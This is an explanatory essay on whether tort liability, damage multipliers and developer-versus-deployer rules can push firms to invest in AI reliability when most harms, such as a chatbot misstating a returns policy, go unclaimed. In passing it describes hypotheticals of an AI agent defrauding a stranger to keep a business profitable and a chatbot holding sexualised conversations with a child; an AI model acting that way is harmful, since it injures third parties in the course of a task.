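# Whether liability can make firms invest in AI reliability when most harms go unclaimed

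## How liability is meant to work, and what it means for a harm to go unclaimed

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. Courts use it to compensate people who have suffered a loss. It also gives firms a financial reason to prevent harm, since prevention can save them money they would otherwise have to pay for the damage. Firms that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) are subject to liability like any others. But most people who suffer a harm never ask anyone to pay for it, a problem much older than AI. A firm may then pay for only a small part of the damage its AI's errors cause, so it has less reason to spend money on reducing them.

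Suppose a retailer accepts returns for 60 days, but the chatbot on its website gives the limit as 30 days. Ten thousand customers who bought something between 30 and 60 days ago get this answer, keep goods they wanted to send back, and lose $40 each, or $400,000 in total. Hardly any of them has lost enough to justify a lawsuit, and most do not know that they have lost anything. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in the UK, gives businesses a very similar example in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), in which an AI agent that handles refunds does not always take the shop's extended returns policy into account.

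### Who has to pay

The customers' simplest claim is in contract, the law of enforceable promises. The retailer promised 60 days, so it owes the refund no matter how carefully it set up the chatbot. People who were promised nothing by a firm must usually rely on tort, the law of civil (not criminal) wrongs, which lets an injured person sue for money, called damages. Claims over defective products mix contract and tort, according to Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms*.

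Most tort claims over accidents are for negligence, where a firm must pay only if it took less than reasonable care. According to an article in Lawfare, firms owe this duty of care to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk of injury or property damage, even without a contract. Under strict liability, a firm must pay for the harm it causes however careful it was. Much of the practical difference is in what the claimant has to prove. A negligence claimant has to identify the careless act, such as launching a chatbot without testing it on any questions about returns.

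Negligence is currently the usual rule for AI. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that it is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States, where no state court has clearly settled whether software counts as a product. Treating software as a product may give claimants only a modest advantage. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) recounts how "strict" products liability has moved back towards negligence, because a person who complains of a bad design must now show that a reasonable alternative existed. The European Union's new product liability directive does cover software, if it reaches the market after 9 December 2026, according to a European Parliament summary.

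Scholars disagree about whether negligence or strict liability would serve better. In *The Case for AI Liability*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2025) expects courts in negligence cases to ask narrow questions, such as whether a company used well-established safety techniques. He doubts they would ask whether it was reasonable to build that kind of system at all, given how little anyone knew about controlling it. Strict liability, he argues, makes the firm bear the full cost of its activity, so it invests in precautions until another dollar of precaution prevents only a dollar of harm. Ramakrishnan objects that AI models also bring large benefits to people who never pay the developer, and that strict liability could lead firms to withhold useful functions. Weil's argument also depends on the people harmed actually collecting compensation, because otherwise the firm does not bear the full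 cost.

A regulator can fine a firm without any customer coming forward, although it still has to find out about the error. The money normally goes to the state. Under UK consumer law, a fine can reach 10% of a business's worldwide turnover, and the CMA says the business may also have to compensate customers.

The refund chatbot involves at least two firms. The developer built the underlying AI model, and the retailer is the deployer, the firm that uses the model to serve others. (The EU's AI Act calls the developer a "provider". The definition in the European Commission's *Article 3* also covers a firm that has a system built for it and markets it under its own name.) Customers will normally seek redress from the deployer. The CMA tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even when another company designed it.

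English private law reaches much the same result by another route. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how the law applies to new technology, concluded in July 2026 that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI tool, because the tool is not a person. But *New statement on liability for AI harms*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, reports that a court would probably treat what a chatbot on a business's website tells customers as the business's own statement. Whether the business can recover its costs from the chatbot's developer depends mainly on the contract between them. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the taskforce also thinks developers of general-purpose models are less exposed to liability when the harm comes from uses they could not foresee or that others tested badly.

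### What spending on reliability buys

Reliability here means how rarely an AI system produces false, harmful or unauthorised output. The retailer can improve it with fairly simple measures: loading the current returns policy into the system, testing it on real questions before launch, and paying an employee to read a sample of conversations. The CMA recommends all of these, as well as correcting problems quickly.

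Other measures are open mainly to the developer, who can train the model on better data or train it to admit when it does not know an answer instead of inventing one. Developers can also pay for alignment work, which aims to make a model do what its developers and users intend. Weil expects liability to draw money into alignment, interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model) and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

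Suppose that a $30,000 round of testing would have caught the refund error. The test would have been worthwhile for everyone taken together, since it prevents a loss of $400,000. But if the retailer expects to pay out only $22,000 for the error, it saves money by skipping the test. Economists call it underdeterrence when a firm forgoes prevention that costs less than the harm it would avoid, because other people bear much of that harm. The fraction of the harm that the firm pays for is its liability share, or *p*, which is 5.5% in this example. One proposed cure is to multiply the damages in successful claims by 1/*p*.

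The retailer has other reasons to care, since customers who feel cheated shop elsewhere. Weil accepts that this puts some pressure on firms whose own users suffer the harm, but says the pressure is weak when the harm is hard to detect.

### The steps from harm to payment

The standard account of why *p* would be so low comes from *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980), which divides the early stages of a dispute into naming, blaming and claiming. Naming means recognising an experience as an injury. The paper's example is shipyard workers who took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years of installing insulation, until they came to see the trouble as a disease, asbestosis. Blaming means holding someone else responsible, and claiming means asking that person or firm for a remedy. If the firm refuses, the claimant may still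 have to find a lawyer, sue, win and collect the money.

If a retailer refunds on the first complaint, the later steps are unnecessary. But if a case has to go through all seven steps, and half the people at each step go on to the next, fewer than one in a hundred will be left at the end. Felstiner and colleagues held that most people drop out before any lawyer or court hears of the matter, and they thought naming might be the most important step.

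Harms from AI errors seem especially likely to go unnoticed. A model writes a false answer in the same fluent, confident style as a true one. The customer who reads "30 days" has no reason to check, and leaves believing she never had a right to a refund. Outright nonsense would have done her less harm, because she would have noticed it. Such errors are also hard for researchers to count by asking people. Fitzgerald and Dickins observed in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts* that surveys in general have no hope of recording many injuries that nobody perceives.

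Felstiner and colleagues pointed out that a researcher could find the victims of unfair loans by reading the loan documents. A researcher could use chat logs in the same way to find people harmed by AI, but usually only the developer or the deployer has the logs.

Blaming is harder too. The false answer may come from the model, from an outdated document the retailer supplied, or from the retailer's instructions to the chatbot, and the customer cannot tell which. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI harms in general are difficult to trace to particular design choices, and that responsibility is spread over developers, application builders, deployers and users. In the refund case, the customer at least knows whose website she was on, whereas a patient whose insurer used AI to deny a treatment may not know that software was involved.

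Some people also blame the AI itself. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented accidents involving AI, such as a system that deletes a company's data. About 36% of them put some of the fault on the AI system. Participants were then told that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and were asked to divide the fault again. In 73% of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, some of its share moved to the victim or the person using the AI, although the deployer could have taken all of it. Much of this shift came from increasing the remaining shares in proportion, but in 27% the victim or the user received more fault than that would explain. One participant raised the victim's share from 10% to 25% and lowered the deployer's from 40% to 30%.

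The participants were judging other people's misfortunes, so the experiment does not show how often real victims fail to blame a firm. It is more relevant to how much a winning claimant receives, because American courts commonly reduce damages by the victim's share of the fault, and a few states award none if the victim was at all at fault. In the refund case, the customer is both the victim and the user.

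Later steps bring more familiar obstacles. No lawyer working for a share of the proceeds will take a $40 case. Proof can be a problem in larger cases. According to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, many tort scholars have concluded that claimants will ordinarily be unable to prove negligence because AI decisions are opaque. They may be too pessimistic. The law professor Anat Lior argues in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that fact alone. Ramakrishnan would let juries draw a similar inference whenever a model has clearly malfunctioned. *Acting with AI* (2026) points out that missing records are not neutral if the developer or deployer controlled the logging.

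### Unclaimed and unclaimable harm

The refund customers have a right to their money, but most of them will never use it, so their harm is unclaimed. A harm is unclaimable when the law gives the injured person no right in the first place. The same false sentence can cause either kind of harm. Suppose a shopper reads "30 days" on an unconnected website that only passes on AI-generated answers and labels them as such. Slaughter and May report that the UK taskforce thinks a person who does this, with no knowledge or belief about the content, probably has no responsibility for its accuracy.

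Ramakrishnan calls such gaps "remedial black holes". In his example, a user asks an AI agent to keep an online business profitable, and the agent does so by defrauding a stranger. Even if the developer tested the agent carelessly, American negligence law gives the stranger no claim against the developer, because it imposes no general duty to avoid causing purely financial loss to people with whom one has no special relationship. The rule dates back at least to *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), in which New York's highest court refused damages to a lender who had relied on a carelessly prepared audit. In most circumstances, negligence law also gives no claim for severe emotional distress. On Ramakrishnan's reading, this includes the distress of a child with whom a chatbot has had sexualised conversations.

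The law deliberately leaves some harm unclaimable. Under negligence, a firm that took reasonable care owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, and the threat of paying if it takes less care can be enough incentive. In the black holes, a careless firm owes nothing either, so that threat is missing.

The right remedy depends on whether the injured person has a legal claim. Simpler complaint forms, or a class action (one lawsuit on behalf of many people with similar claims), can help people use a right they already have. Neither these nor a damages multiplier helps people who have no claim, because there are no damages to multiply. Unclaimable harm calls for a fine or a change in the law. Ramakrishnan wants judges to extend the duty of care to AI agents whose acts would be wrongful if a human did them. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill that would make the developer pay in many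 such cases, if neither the user nor any firm that modified the model intended or could have foreseen what it did.

### Three claim rates, and why none of them is *p*

Researchers use "claim rate" for at least three different figures. Some mean the share of harmed people who ask anyone for redress. Others mean the share of adverse decisions, such as refused refunds or insurance claims, that people appeal. In class actions, the term usually means the share of class members who send in a form to receive settlement money. All three can apply to the refund case. Suppose the chatbot formally refused 2,000 refund requests, the other 8,000 customers only asked about the rule and gave up, and a class action later settles on behalf of 6,000 customers.

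| What is counted | Number who act | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed customers who seek redress on their own | 400 | 10,000 harmed customers | 4% |
| Refusals that customers appeal | 100 | 2,000 refusals | 5% |
| Class members who file for settlement money | 600 | 6,000 class members | 10% |

Calculating *p* requires amounts of money as well as numbers of people. Suppose the retailer refunds 250 of the 400 customers who complained, at a cost of $10,000. If the settlement is claims-made, the retailer pays only those who file, and giving $20 to each of the 600 adds $12,000. The total of $22,000 is 5.5% of the harm. If the retailer instead agrees to a common fund of $120,000, which it must pay however few people file, its total is $130,000 and *p* rises to 32.5%, even though every figure in the table stays the same.

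Firms reject some claims and settle others for less than the loss, which pulls *p* below the share of people who claim. But *p* can be well above that share if the people with the largest losses are the most likely to claim. An appeal rate also leaves out everyone who never received a formal decision, which in this example is four customers in five.

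## Theory: how much a firm spends on reliability when it pays for only part of the harm

A firm minimizing its costs spends on prevention until the next dollar would save it less than a dollar. Suppose the retailer pays an employee $30 an hour to read chatbot conversations. The first hours catch the worst mistakes, and each later hour catches less. If the retailer had to pay for all the harm, it would stop when another hour would prevent only $30 of harm. With a liability share of 5.5%, it stops when another hour would still prevent about $545 of harm, because it would pay only $30 of that.

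In general, the firm chooses the spending that minimises the cost of prevention plus *p* times the harm, while the socially best level minimises the cost of prevention plus all of the harm. If *p* is below 1, the firm stops spending when one more dollar would still prevent 1/*p* dollars of harm. Multiplying damages by 1/*p* corrects this, because the firm then expects to pay *p* × (harm/*p*), which equals the harm.

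### From fines to punitive damages

*Deterrence and Damages* (Craswell, 1999) finds an early version of this remedy in Cesare Beccaria's work of 1766 and a more explicit one in Jeremy Bentham's of 1802. The remedy owes its present prominence to *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968), which considers a criminal who faces a probability *p* of conviction and a punishment *f*. If he is indifferent to risk, only the product of *p* and *f* matters to him, so the state can halve the chance of conviction, double the punishment and get the same number of offences. Becker also pointed out that convicting more people takes police and courts, whereas a fine costs society almost nothing, because other people gain what the offender loses. For such offenders, the cheapest policy is therefore a very high fine imposed on very few of them.

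Becker's *p* is a probability and the liability share is a fraction of the harm, but the two are nearly equivalent for a firm whose AI makes thousands of small errors.

In *Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) showed that if an act does harm *h* and the injurer is fined with probability *p*, the best fine is *h*/*p*, because the expected fine is then *p*(*h*/*p*) = *h*. They applied the same reasoning to private lawsuits in *Punitive Damages* (1998), arguing that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages, which come on top of compensation, if and only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. American law instead emphasizes how reprehensible the conduct was and how rich the defendant is.

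Calandrillo (2010) accepts that a firm may owe punitive damages without having done anything outrageous. On this view, an ordinary mistake about return dates that almost nobody notices calls for a larger damages multiplier than a scandal in which every victim sues.

### A worked example

The harm caused by underdeterrence depends on how quickly harm falls as spending rises. One possible answer comes from neural scaling laws, which predict how a model's errors decline as developers add training data or computing power. The decline follows a power law, so each doubling of the data removes the same percentage of the remaining error. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses this form to model a firm's safety-related costs, which fall as *b*/*n*^β, where *n* is the number of data points the firm uses for safety training and β measures how easily the model learns from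 them. Doubling the data removes about 19% of the harm if β = 0.3 and half if β = 1.

Suppose that harm is *H* when *n* is 1, that each unit of safety work costs *w*, and that the firm's output is fixed. A strictly liable firm that pays for a share *p* of the harm then minimises *wn* + *pH*/*n*^β, and calculus gives its choice as

*n* = (β*pH*/*w*)^(1/(1+β))

Tsoy derives a formula of the same shape for a firm's investment and notes that the economists Gordon and Loeb used the same form of cost function in 2002 for information security breaches. The liability share *p* and the figures below do not come from Tsoy, whose model measures how strongly a firm's profits respond to its costs.

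This firm spends *p*^(1/(1+β)) times as much on reliability as a firm that pays for all the harm it causes. At a liability share of 4% and β = 0.3, it spends about 8% as much and causes about 2.1 times as much harm. A firm that would spend $3 million and cause $10 million of harm under full liability now spends about $250,000 and causes $21 million of harm. It saves about $2.75 million on prevention, and the people its errors affect lose an extra $11 million.

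At β = 1 the firm spends 20% of what it would under full liability. This is a smaller cut, but it leaves five times as much harm. Underdeterrence does more damage when safety work is more productive, because each dollar the firm withholds would have prevented more harm.

Both values of β are illustrative, so the dollar figures are not forecasts. Tsoy limits the power law to lower-impact errors that more data and training can reduce, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophic risks. The formula also omits customer pressure and any harm that no amount of training can remove. Because it holds output fixed, it can't show whether a firm uses AI too much. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) describes how firms too poor to pay for all the harm they cause may engage in too much risky activity as well as take too little care. A retailer that pays for 5.5% of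 its chatbot's errors has the same reason to use the chatbot for too many tasks.

### Why negligence can work at a lower liability share

The calculation assumes strict liability, but negligence is currently the usual rule for AI. Suppose a precaution costs $0.2 million and cuts expected harm from $1.0 million to $0.4 million. It is worth taking because it prevents three dollars of harm for every dollar spent.

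Under strict liability, the firm pays for a share *p* of the harm whether or not it takes the precaution. The precaution saves it *p* × $0.6 million, which exceeds the $0.2 million cost only if *p* is above 1/3. Under negligence, a firm that takes the precaution owes nothing for the $0.4 million of harm that still happens. If a firm that skips the precaution owes for all the harm it causes, taking it saves *p* × $1.0 million, which exceeds the cost if *p* is above 1/5.

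*Should Tort Damages Be Multiplied?* (Hylton and Miceli, 2005) describes this as a multiplier already built into negligence, because carelessness increases the firm's liability by more than it increases the harm. In this example the multiplier is 1.0/0.6, or about 1.7.

Negligence's advantage disappears if the careless firm can show that some of the harm would have happened anyway. If the firm proves that $0.4 million of the harm would have occurred even with the precaution, it owes only for the other $0.6 million, and the threshold rises back to 1/3. Earlier economists had agreed that negligence works better than strict liability when injurers sometimes escape paying. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005) found in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* that once the law limits liability in this way, negligence has no advantage over strict liability for harm that victims do not sue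 over.

Courts do not always let a defendant subtract the unavoidable harm. Craswell notes that they usually make no reduction if the firm can show only that a similar accident might have happened despite proper care. An AI firm may be able to show more by running its stored customer questions through the version it should have released and checking which customers would still have received a wrong answer. The comparison would be less conclusive for models that can answer the same question differently each time.

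At a liability share of 4%, the firm skips the precaution under either version of negligence. A multiplier above 5 is enough to change that if a careless firm owes for all the harm, and one above about 8.3 is enough if it owes only for the avoidable part. The full multiplier of 1/*p*, which is 25 here, is necessary only for precautions whose benefits barely exceed their costs.

Negligence has a corresponding weakness because the court must identify the precaution. If judges ask only whether a developer used well-established techniques, as Weil expects, negligence gives the developer no reason to pay for research into better ones, whatever the multiplier. Strict liability rewards any measure that reduces harm, even if courts don't know about it.

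### What if the multiplier is wrong?

A court needs to know *p* to calculate the multiplier 1/*p*, but it sees only the people who sued. The power-law example suggests that a rough estimate may still achieve most of what the exact multiplier would. The table shows the same firm, with β = 0.3 and a true liability share of 4%, under strict liability with different multipliers.

| Damages multiplier | Spending on prevention | Harm left | Total cost |
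|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no multiplier) | $0.3m | $21.0m | $21.3m |
| 3 | $0.6m | $16.3m | $16.9m |
| 12.5 | $1.8m | $11.7m | $13.5m |
| 25 (equal to 1/*p*) | $3.0m | $10.0m | $13.0m |
| 50 | $5.1m | $8.5m | $13.6m |

Tripling damages, as American antitrust law does, removes just over half of the avoidable cost. Setting the multiplier at half or double the correct figure adds only about 4% or 5% to the lowest possible total cost.

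Larger errors in the multiplier are more serious. Suppose the court multiplies damages by 25 when people claim for a quarter of the harm. The firm then expects to pay for 6.25 times the harm it does. It spends $12.3 million to reduce the harm to $6.6 million, for a total of $18.8 million, compared with $14.8 million if there were no multiplier. This is overdeterrence, in which a firm spends more on prevention than the harm it avoids is worth. A real firm might withdraw a useful product instead. A large multiplier is therefore safe only when there is good evidence that *p* is very low.

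Juries may not apply the formula even when they have it. In Viscusi's *The Challenge of Punitive Damages Mathematics*, 353 people eligible for jury service were asked to apply numerical instructions for punitive damages to a series of cases. Few arrived at the correct sums, and many dropped the formula when they had another number to use, such as one from the claimant's lawyer or from media reports of similar awards.

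### When *p* depends on what the firm does

So far, *p* has stayed the same whatever the firm did. Craswell shows how much depends on that assumption. In his example, a firm runs a 1% risk of a toxic leak that would do $6 million of damage, and it could alter its operations to reduce that damage to $5 million. The alteration saves society $10,000 on average. If the firm has a 25% chance of being liable for a leak, the alteration saves it only $2,500, and multiplying damages by four raises its saving to the full $10,000.

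Now suppose that making the alteration also makes a firm look more responsible, so its chance of being liable drops to 10%. Its expected liability falls by exactly $10,000, from $15,000 to $5,000, so the firm has the right incentive without a multiplier. If the chance drops only to 20%, the right multiplier is two. If it drops to 5%, even ordinary damages deter too much. Craswell concludes that a single multiplier for all defendants should usually be smaller than 1/*p*, and that 1/*p* is reliable only if the court recalculates it for each defendant.

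His example fits errors that end up in court, where a careful firm can produce its test records and often win. It fits the refund chatbot less well, because better internal testing does not make the remaining victims less likely to complain.

Some good practices raise *p*. Suppose the retailer starts checking its chatbot's answers and writes to customers who received a wrong one. This cuts the harm from $400,000 to $200,000, but the letters prompt more people to claim, and the liability share rises from 5.5% to 20%. The retailer's bill rises from $22,000 to $40,000, not counting the cost of the checking. A constant multiplier would enlarge this penalty for telling customers. Recalculating the multiplier would remove it. The court would multiply by about 18 without the checks and letters and by 5 with them, so the retailer would owe $400,000 in the first case and $200,000 in the second.

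A multiplier based on an average also leads a firm to spend on the wrong errors. Suppose a chatbot has two faults that each cause $100,000 of harm. Customers easily notice the first and recover half their losses, but they rarely notice the second and recover only 2%. The average share is 26%, so a court that knew only the average would multiply damages by about 3.8. The firm would then expect to pay about $192,000 for the obvious fault and under $8,000 for the hidden one. The total matches the $200,000 of harm, but the firm has too much reason to fix the obvious fault and far too little to fix the hidden one.

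Craswell discusses two other ways to correct incentives without calculating 1/*p* for each defendant. One is a constant fine, the same for every violation. It is easier to administer, but the firm gains nothing by making its violations less severe, so the fine usually has to be larger than damages under a constant multiplier. In the version of the leak example where the chance of liability falls from 25% to 20%, the right fine is $20 million, while damages under the best constant multiplier are $10 million or $12 million.

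The other is to tighten the legal standard. If the ideal risk of a leak is 1% and firms are settling for 1.5%, the law can require 0.75%. Firms at 1.5% then violate the rule more obviously and are more likely to be punished. For a chatbot, the law might limit wrong answers to somewhat below the rate that would be ideal if every victim claimed. A regulator could enforce this limit by testing the chatbot, without waiting for anyone to notice an error.

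### Mistakes about who was careless

If courts never made mistakes, negligence liability would not overdeter firms. A careful firm would owe nothing, even if damages were multiplied by twenty-five. Craswell observes that the penalty could in theory rise without limit and firms would still do no more than comply.

Real courts sometimes hold careful defendants liable. Suppose the firm in the negligence example takes the $0.2 million precaution, and courts wrongly blame it for one-tenth of the claims over the remaining $0.4 million of harm. With a liability share of 4% and a multiplier of 25, it expects to pay $40,000 for those mistakes. Taking the precaution is still cheaper, at a total of $240,000, than being careless and paying $1.0 million. But the firm has a reason to spend up to $40,000 on things that only make it look careful, and a larger multiplier would increase that sum.

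This gives the law an economic reason to consider how reprehensible a firm's conduct was. If only grossly negligent firms risk punitive damages, courts are unlikely to impose them on a careful firm by mistake, and Craswell notes that the awards can then safely exceed 1/*p*. Calandrillo and Polinsky and Shavell would object that most harm from ordinary carelessness then gets no multiplier. Their objection seems stronger for AI errors that few people notice. A chatbot's misstatement of a returns policy is rarely reprehensible, and a retailer that pays for only 5.5% of the harm, with no multiplier, has little reason to prevent it.

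### Firms that cannot pay

A multiplier also works only if the firm can pay the increased damages. Shavell shows that an injurer with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because it can lose no more than it has. He also gives the example of an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

A firm that lacks money pays small losses in full and escapes only the part of a large loss that exceeds its assets, whereas a low claim rate lets it pay a fraction of every loss. A damages multiplier corrects for a low claim rate, but it can raise the bill above what the firm owns. In the power-law example, people claim for $400,000 of the $10 million of harm, so a multiplier of 25 raises the firm's bill to $10 million. A start-up with $2 million would lose everything at a multiplier of five, and a higher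 multiplier would not increase what it pays.

Shavell finds that insolvency weakens the incentive to take care less under negligence than under strict liability, since a firm can escape liability altogether by taking proper care. Even a fairly poor firm may have enough to lose to make that worthwhile. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan add that a lack of assets sometimes leads firms to spend too much on care. Money spent on precautions is no longer available to claimants, so they bear part of the cost. A shortage of assets can therefore partly offset a shortage of claims, but this effect is coincidental and a poor basis for designing a liability system.

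Insurance could give claimants someone to collect from, but poor firms have little reason to buy it. Shavell calculates that if the injurer with $30,000 bought $100,000 of coverage, 70% of the premium would cover losses it would not otherwise have to pay. The state can make insurance compulsory or require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) that such rules may keep some firms with few assets out of worthwhile activities.

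Compulsory insurance also improves care only if the insurer can see how careful the firm is and charge accordingly. If it cannot, the firm has less reason to be careful than it would without insurance. Shavell contrasts safety devices, which an insurer can often check cheaply, with the training of a nuclear plant's operators, which it may be unable to judge. An AI firm's insurer could probably confirm that a test took place, but it would find it harder to judge whether the test resembled customers' actual requests.

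### Larger awards attract more claims

In the refund example, 1/*p* is about 18, so a customer who lost $40 would receive about $727. Some customers who would never sue for $40 would sue for $727, which raises *p* and makes 18 too high a multiplier. Hylton and Miceli give an extreme case in which one victim in ten sues, the court multiplies damages by ten, and the larger award leads all the other victims to sue. The injurer then pays ten times the harm.

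The correct multiplier times the liability share *it produces* equals 1. Suppose multiplying damages by five would raise *p* from 5.5% to 20% by encouraging more refund customers to claim. Five is then correct, and a court that used 18, the multiplier based on the original 5.5%, would make the firm pay far more than the harm it caused.

Using data from two RAND Corporation studies of litigation, Hylton and Miceli estimated that the right multiplier is roughly two for American torts as a whole and about 1.5 for car accidents. They found no case on these grounds for multiplying damages in medical malpractice. They call the estimates preliminary, and the figures do not carry over easily to AI. Car accidents made up half of all tort claims, and people generally know when a car has hit them. In the model, victims can identify the injurer and fail to sue only because suing costs too much. But a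 customer who believes that the limit really was 30 days will not sue, whether the damages are $40 or $727.

For harm that people fail to notice, then, *p* should depend less on the size of the award, and the right multiplier should stay closer to 1/*p*. Larger awards might still raise *p* indirectly, by making it profitable for lawyers to search for victims and tell them about the harm.

More claims also mean more spending on lawyers. Hylton and Miceli describe an injurer who can spend $20 to cut the chance of a $100 loss from 75% to 25%, when a lawsuit would cost each side $61. If victims can't sue, the injurer takes no care and the average loss is $75. If they can sue, the injurer takes care, but the total cost of care, remaining losses and lawsuits is $75.50, so society is 50 cents worse off.

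The right multiplier in the example therefore depends on the goal: it is 1.38 if the injurer is to bear the full cost of carelessness, including the cost of lawsuits, but less than 0.61 if the total cost to society is to be as low as possible, because then no victim finds it worthwhile to sue. The gap widens as lawsuits become more expensive relative to the loss. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Costly Litigation and Optimal Damages*, also reject the rule that damages should equal the harm once litigation costs count. They assume that those costs rise with the damages at stake, so a multiplier makes each case more expensive as well as bringing more cases. For $40 losses, separate lawsuits are a wasteful way to discipline a firm at almost any multiplier, which is a reason to look for ways to handle many claims at once.

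### Paying the extra money to the state

The firm's incentive depends on what it pays, and the victim's incentive to sue depends on what she receives. Polinsky and the economist Yeon-Koo Che treated these as separate amounts in *Decoupling Liability* (1991). The retailer could pay $727 for each successful claim, with $40 going to the customer and $687 to the state. The customer then has no more reason to sue than before, so the multiplier does not lead to many more claims. According to Craswell, most differences between paying victims and paying the state do not change how much a penalty deters.

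Settlements can undo this split. The customer would get $40 from a judgment and the retailer would lose $727, so both are better off with any private deal between those figures. If they settle for $200, the customer gets five times her loss, the retailer pays little more than a quarter of what it should, and the state gets nothing. News of such deals would also attract the extra claimants that the split was meant to keep away. To prevent this, the state would have to find out about settlements and take a share of them too.

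Decoupling also leaves the shortage of claims unchanged. If customers receive only their $40, *p* stays at 5.5%, and the retailer's whole incentive depends on very large payments in a small number of cases. Paying claimants somewhat more than their loss would bring in more of them and allow a smaller multiplier, but it would also increase litigation. If claimants received nothing, the award would become a fine, and customers would gain nothing by reporting an error.

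## Theory: who invests when developers, deployers and users share the risk

In the examples so far, the firm that chose how much to spend on reliability also paid the claims. With AI, these are often different firms. The developer can make the model more accurate, and the deployer can check its output. But a claim against one gives the other no reason to act unless a contract or the price of the model passes the cost along.

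### Checking the answer or improving the model

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model an expert who chooses between a safe course and a risky one, such as a doctor choosing between an established drug and surgery. The risky course benefits the expert, but in bad circumstances it harms the client more than it benefits the expert. The expert can buy a recommendation from an AI system that sometimes hallucinates, giving a confident and plausible answer with no sound basis. The expert can also pay to check the recommendation, which exposes only some hallucinations. The developer can pay to make hallucinations rarer. Buyers know the technology's baseline accuracy, but they cannot see what this developer has added to it.

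If the expert has to pay for the harm, he checks exactly as much as he should, because he bears both the cost of checking and the cost of any harm that checking would have prevented. But the developer then spends nothing on accuracy, because it pays for no accidents and cannot charge more for an improvement that buyers cannot see.

If the developer has to pay instead, it has a reason to improve the model. Suppose circumstances are bad with probability *q*, in which case the risky course causes harm *H*. A hallucination favours the risky course half the time, by chance, so each one that the expert does not catch costs the developer *qH*/2 on average. The developer improves the model until preventing one more would cost more than that. This is still too little improvement, because the developer ignores the expert's own benefit from better advice. The expert also has less reason to check, and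 may use the AI partly to shift the blame if things go wrong. An expert who values his reputation and knows he will not check may instead avoid both the AI and the risky course when he should have chosen them.

The paper illustrates the trade-off with invented numbers. The risky course is worth 4 to the expert. It causes harm of 20 in bad circumstances, which arise 30% of the time, and costs him another 4 in reputation. A check costs 0.2 and exposes 80% of hallucinations. The table applies the paper's formulas to these numbers. Accuracy is the share of recommendations that are not hallucinations, and the last column shows the expert and developer's combined gain after subtracting all harm and costs.

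| Baseline accuracy | Who is liable | Accuracy after investment | Does the expert check? | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Expert | 50% | Yes | 1.12 |
| 50% | Developer | 63% | No | 0.99 |
| 80% | Expert | 80% | Yes | 2.04 |
| 80% | Developer | 89% | No | 2.19 |

When baseline accuracy is 50%, the expert's checks are worth more than the 13 percentage points of accuracy that a liable developer would add. At 80%, the developer's improvement is worth more because there are fewer hallucinations for the expert to catch. The two rules are equally good at about 65%. More generally, De Chiara and colleagues prove that liability for the expert can be the better rule only if checking is worth its cost and baseline accuracy is in a middle range. Above some level of accuracy, liability for the developer is always better. The law might therefore have to move liability from deployers to developers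 as AI improves.

Better checking can also make the AI less accurate. Suppose the developer is liable, but the expert checks anyway to protect his reputation and catches 80% of hallucinations. The developer pays only for the 20% he misses, so it gains one-fifth as much from preventing a hallucination as it would if he didn't check. It may then prefer a mediocre model that the expert keeps checking to one good enough for him to trust without checking. Some loss of accuracy is sensible, since there is little point in paying twice to stop the same error. But De Chiara and colleagues show that accuracy can fall too far, because the developer ignores the effect on the expert's profits.

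Under a compromise in which the developer pays only if the expert has checked, experts would check too much, sometimes only to escape liability. Courts would also need proof that the check took place. Once the model was accurate enough that nobody checked it, the developer would owe nothing and would stop investing.

### What happens to both rules when clients rarely claim

De Chiara and colleagues assume that whoever is liable pays for all the harm. The rest of this paragraph is an inference from their model, not one of their results. If clients collect only a share *p* of their losses, preventing a hallucination is worth *p* × *qH*/2 to a liable developer. In the example with a 50% baseline, a developer adds 13 percentage points of accuracy if it pays for all the harm, but only 0.7 points at the refund chatbot's liability share of 5.5%.

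A liable expert responds more abruptly to unclaimed losses than a liable developer does, because he either pays for a check or does not. With the same numbers, he stops checking once clients recover less than about 57% of their losses, while a liable developer would still have more than half of its incentive to invest. Rare claims may therefore weaken the case for making deployers liable more than the case for making developers liable, because the case for deployer liability depends on deployers checking.

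As *p* falls, the results under both rules approach the result without liability, where only concern for reputation restrains the expert and the developer invests nothing. Publishing reliable accuracy figures would help somewhat. De Chiara and colleagues find that if buyers could see a model's accuracy, making the expert liable would produce the right amount of both checking and investment, because the developer could charge for its improvements. But an expert whose clients seldom claim would not pay much for accuracy, even if he could see it.

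### A developer that sells to competing firms

Tsoy considers a developer that supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. The developer first invests in safety and then bargains with each agency over a fee. Each agency can then add its own safety training before competing for customers. The agencies bear the losses from accidents, through damaged reputations or penalties.

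Competition leads the agencies to invest more than would maximise the industry's combined profits. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it expands and takes business from its rivals. The agency gains from that switch, but the industry as a whole does not. For five agencies whose services are moderately close substitutes, and with the slower of the two learning rates in the scaling-law example, Tsoy's formulas give a safety level about 1.9 times the one that would maximise combined profits.

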